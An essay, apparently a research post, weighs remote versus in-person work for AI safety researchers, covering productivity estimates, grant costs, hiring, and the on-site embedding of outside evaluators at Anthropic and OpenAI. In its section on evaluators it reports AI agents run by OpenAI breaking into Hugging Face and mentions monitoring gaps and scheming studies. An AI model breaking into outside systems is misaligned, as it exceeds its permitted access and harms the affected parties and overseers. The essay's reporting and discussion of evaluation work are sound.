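In *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, a discussion on LessWrong, a job seeker wrote that the vast majority of safety jobs they had found would require moving to London or the United States, usually the Bay Area. A member of the LessWrong team replied that if the site's three staff spent basically all their time building features, as mature technology companies do, they could probably work remotely with "maybe only a 30-40% performance penalty".

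The writer expected the team's actual work, which was different, to suffer more, but did not say how much more. The staff spent a good part of their time working backwards from the goal of solving alignment to what they should do now. They were then in the middle of a two-week sprint of alignment research and wanted to be able to change direction at short notice. If one of three people decides on Tuesday that the plan is wrong, the other two need to understand why before they can do useful work on Wednesday.

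The writer had previously worked remotely for a technology company with quarterly planning. Distance barely mattered for most projects because the company organised them to suit remote work. A couple of later projects slowed down significantly as more people gained a stake in them and became harder to coordinate.

This experience makes the 30–40% figure look rather high. If the old company lost almost nothing by working remotely, it is not obvious why LessWrong would lose a third of its output by doing the same. Perhaps a team of three has nobody to spare for the planning that makes remote work go smoothly. The large studies also found smaller effects. Trip.com's engineers wrote as much code on a hybrid schedule as in the office, although that trial did not test fully remote work.

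The estimate is also one person's guess about an arrangement the team was not using. The writer had wanted to do alignment work remotely, but changed their mind after failing to find a suitable job. So they had no prior attachment to offices, though they may since have come to see the advantages of the job they took.

If the estimate is right, a remote team would need 4.3 to 5 people to match three in one room. Hiring the extra people might not help much, because each one adds coordination work, and the writer thought alignment organisations were already severely short of people who could manage it.

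The writer thought LessWrong was an extreme case but that the same reasoning applied to most alignment organisations. These organisations are small, newcomers need a lot of background knowledge, and the field has not yet agreed on its basic questions and methods. If this is right, the loss from working apart should shrink as a line of research matures. A team that runs the same safety tests on each new model should find remote work easier than the team that first had to decide what to test.

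### A grant that lasts twice as long

Even a loss of 40% can be worth accepting if living elsewhere is cheap enough. Take an independent researcher with a grant of $100,000. The figures here are only illustrative. If the researcher needs $60,000 a year in Berkeley, the grant lasts 20 months. If $30,000 is enough somewhere else, it lasts 40 months. Working away then produces more in total until the loss of output passes 50%, which comes from:

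1 − (yearly cost away ÷ yearly cost in the hub)

If the researcher were 30% to 40% less productive away from Berkeley, the 40 months away would produce the same amount of work as 24 to 28 months there. The researcher would get four to eight months' more work out of the same grant.

But the work would take 29 to 33 months, compared with 20 in Berkeley. Many safety researchers expect much more capable AI soon, so a result that comes a year late may be worth far less to them.

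The answer also depends heavily on how much the researcher can save. One effective altruist who spent a few months in San Francisco estimated that living there cost about $1,100 a month more than living in a cheaper part of Europe. More than half of the difference was membership of a shared office. This person slept in a very cheap shared flat and ate beans, protein powder and leftovers from the office. If the researcher with the grant could save only $1,100 a month by leaving, the break-even loss would fall from 50% to 22%, and the LessWrong estimate would favour staying.

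For an organisation, rent is a smaller part of the total cost of a researcher. If an employee costs $300,000 a year, including computing and management, and letting them live somewhere cheaper saves $30,000, the move is worthwhile only if their output falls by less than 10%. This may be one reason the researcher who moved to Las Vegas was working independently.

Some effective altruists think such savings hardly matter. One argued that people can never save more than they spend, whereas the right city might multiply what they achieve by ten. Nobody in that discussion had evidence of a tenfold gain. Someone who had lived in Oxford for several years thought most people overestimate what they get from a hub, especially after the first one to three months. This person had friends in hubs who worked from home most days. But someone who had moved from London back to Melbourne suspected their impact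 had dropped a lot, despite still travelling to a conference once or twice a year.

These are all personal impressions from people who had already chosen where to live. If most of the benefits do come in the first few months, a researcher could spend those months in Berkeley and the rest of the grant period somewhere cheaper.

### Employers that accept remote staff

Requiring people to work in the same place also keeps some from applying, a loss that is harder to see. A reader in the LessWrong discussion asked why organisations that consider alignment the most important problem in history weren't more willing to hire people who couldn't move, and doubted that willingness to relocate was related closely enough to skill to justify ruling anyone out.

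Others thought the problem was important enough that the applicants should make the sacrifice. One asked how someone could believe the stakes were so high and still refuse to move. A former Bay Area resident replied that they had been very unhappy there and would not spend what might be the last years of their life miserable.

By the LessWrong estimate, if remote work lowers productivity by 30%, a remote candidate has to be 43% more productive to begin with than the best person willing to move to be worth hiring. If the loss is 40%, the candidate has to be 67% more productive. Few candidates would be that much better in a job that many people can do well. But in a field where only a few people understand a particular problem, the best of them may easily be that much better than the next applicant.

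At the time of the discussion, 80,000 Hours listed 112 jobs in AI safety and policy, with 61 in San Francisco, 16 in London and 35 elsewhere or remote. The two cities had nearly 70% of the jobs, which supports the job seeker's complaint, but the count doesn't distinguish employers that require attendance from those that only have an office there.

Two safety organisations were more flexible. FAR AI is based in the Bay Area, but a commenter who had spoken to Adam Gleave of FAR AI a couple of months earlier understood that it was friendly to remote work. The commenter warned that this might have changed since then. The Center on Long-Term Risk preferred its summer research fellows to work from its London office, but it would consider people who could not relocate and had taken one fully remote fellow the year before.

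The center's policy is consistent with the view that its fellowship works less well remotely, but not so much less that it should reject a good candidate. One remote fellow is too few to show how well the arrangement worked, though the center was willing to do it again.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

The strongest recent case for working in person concerns people who check whether AI companies handle their models safely. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

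In the past, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, by the safety evaluator Apollo Research (2026), argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for a long time before releasing it. The danger also depends on company practices that an evaluator can't learn about by testing the finished model, such as whether monitoring covers every copy of the model and how staff respond when one behaves strangely.

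By late November 2026, both companies had made agreements with evaluators, most of which describe some kind of work on site:

| Evaluator | Company | Arrangement | Place of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Desks at Anthropic |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | On site at OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Researchers who study models during training | At OpenAI |
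| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | "Within OpenAI" |
| METR | OpenAI | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring | Not stated |

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists office space among what METR's team received, though the team may not use it every day. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will work onsite at OpenAI, which will supply devices and a temporary workspace. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's researchers will also work at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the phrase "within OpenAI", which could refer to the building or only to the company's computer systems. Given OpenAI's rules for a secure on-site environment, Apollo and METR may well work there too.

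### A desk without a conversation

Working on site helps an evaluator mainly if people there are free to talk. An engineer might mention over lunch that a monitoring system often breaks, even if this isn't documented. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

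Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. OpenAI's terms are much narrower. Von Arx thought that only two of the four evaluators could really talk to employees, and said none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

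Apollo also can't publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo could still use the conversations to decide where to look. But an evaluator at OpenAI may be unable to ask someone a few desks away who knows the answer, while a remote employee could quickly find out on Slack.

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements and noted that OpenAI had entered them voluntarily, but concluded that they did not meet Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) made this criticism more harshly. Mother Jones is not neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Transluce's terms support some of its complaints. OpenAI approves Transluce's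 embedded staff and decides whether to grant their requests for more access.

If investigators can see evidence only in a company's building, the length of their visit limits how much they can check. In the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another safety nonprofit, at first had two days on site at OpenAI. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Secure remote access might help in such cases.

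Embedding also separates evaluators from their own colleagues. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French news article, reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. The six evaluators can consult one another, but they can't freely ask the rest of METR for advice about what they find.

Evaluators who work inside a company may also grow too close to the people they are assessing. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admitted that the comparison was imperfect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. These measures deal with money, but someone who has eaten lunch with a team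 for four months may still find it hard to write that the team was careless. An evaluator who works from another city has less of this problem.

### Sorting safety work by type

The need for co-location varies between kinds of safety work, and sometimes between stages of a single project. The last column of this table contains judgements, for which the evidence is best in engineering and mentoring:

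| Work | Done in one place | Done apart | Need for co-location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on unreleased models | OpenAI's agent safety team | Apollo's earlier studies with OpenAI | Impossible apart only if the company forbids remote access |
| Evaluation inside AI companies | METR's team at Anthropic | METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Worse apart, probably by more than it costs |
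| Early conceptual research | MIRI's live-work groups | The Center on Long-Term Risk's remote fellow | Worse apart at some stages |
| Mentoring | MATS | SPAR | Worse apart, often by more than it costs for beginners |
| Software engineering | METR | FAR AI, at the time of the discussion | Worse apart for junior staff |
| Policy work | UK AI Security Institute in London | The institute's San Francisco office | Strong for regular meetings, weak for analysis |
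| Writing and teaching | CFAR's workshops | BlueDot Impact's courses | Usually weak |

Before the new programme, Apollo had already worked with OpenAI as an outside partner. Together they tested training methods meant to stop models from scheming and studied how models change during training. This suggests that outsiders can do some of the work in experiments on unreleased models if the company gives them access or runs part of the experiment for them. It doesn't show that they could have done all of it from outside, and Apollo now wants to be embedded.

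Whether evaluators need to be on site depends on what they are checking. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in the year before its team moved in. A reviewer working remotely can check whether the evidence in a report supports its conclusions, but would have more trouble finding out what the report left out. A reviewer with a narrow question and the right documents has little need to sit with the staff. The lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access covers narrow reviews, including some by the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

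Conceptual researchers need to be together more at some stages of their work than at others. MIRI's staff thought that living together helped them change direction sooner, and LessWrong's team wanted to be in one room while it worked out what to do. Once researchers have chosen a problem, one of them may need several quiet weeks to work on a proof. They could meet for two weeks to agree on a direction and then go home, which would cost much less than moving everyone to Berkeley. This wouldn't work for a team that reconsiders its direction every few days, because it would have to meet too often.

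The case for working in person is stronger for mentoring, because beginners don't always know what to ask. A mentor who sits nearby can notice when a student is stuck on something that should take an hour, while a mentor on a weekly call may not hear about it until the student has spent a week on it. Students can use what they learn for the rest of their careers, so a few months in Berkeley can be worth paying for even if they later work remotely. Remote programmes like SPAR still make sense for people who can't leave a job or get a visa, since they may not find a mentor otherwise.

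Senior software engineers gain from working remotely without interruption, but their junior colleagues lose help, as at the online retailer, and an organisation has to weigh the two. A small team of experienced people has less reason to share an office, unless it is also training someone.

Much policy work depends on meeting officials, and people who do it often have to live in a capital. One office could not put the UK AI Security Institute close to both its own government and the AI companies. People who meet officials only occasionally can travel instead. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has spoken about misaligned AI in the US Senate, which does not require living in Washington. Someone who analyses proposed laws can work almost anywhere, though officials may be more likely to read the analysis if they know its author.

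Writing and teaching depend least on people being in the same place. BlueDot's students can learn the main arguments about AI risk on a weekly video call. CFAR's longer workshops also gave people time to practise and get to know one another. Organisers have a better reason to pay for a venue if they hope participants will later start a project together than if they mainly want to explain a subject.

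### Habit, security or control

Employers may also require attendance for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, such as habit, protecting secrets or keeping an eye on people. The pattern of their rules gives some idea of which reasons matter.

Anthropic and OpenAI ask for very different amounts of attendance for similar jobs, and Google applied one rule across the whole company. This suggests that attendance rules depend largely on company custom, not just the needs of the work. Alternatively, managers may agree about the benefits of an office but disagree about how many good candidates they are willing to lose.

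Security concerns should make attendance rules stricter for people who handle secrets than for everyone else. OpenAI's plan to give Transluce on-site devices fits this. But a company can protect a model by controlling the laptop without requiring its user to be in the building. Anthropic's low attendance minimum suggests it relies on such controls for much of its work, although the jobs that require more attendance may be those involving the most sensitive material. Working on site also doesn't stop people from remembering what they have seen. Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture from METR's team because the evaluators may also work for other companies.

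A wish for control explains many of OpenAI's terms but says little about why the evaluators work on site. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both rules would work just as well if Transluce's staff worked from their own office. A company that cared only about control might prefer that, since evaluators in its building could meet employees who want to talk.

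Whether an employer pays more for attendance is a better test of how much it values having people in the office. An effective altruist who had run a financial technology start-up said the company paid people more if they came in, and thought any organisation that believes in meeting in person should do the same. An employer that wouldn't pay even a small premium for attendance probably doesn't expect much benefit from it.

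Many organisations pay more to staff in expensive cities, usually because of where they live rather than where they work. Someone who works from home in San Francisco every day may get the higher salary, while a colleague who lives in Sheffield and regularly takes the train to a London office may not.
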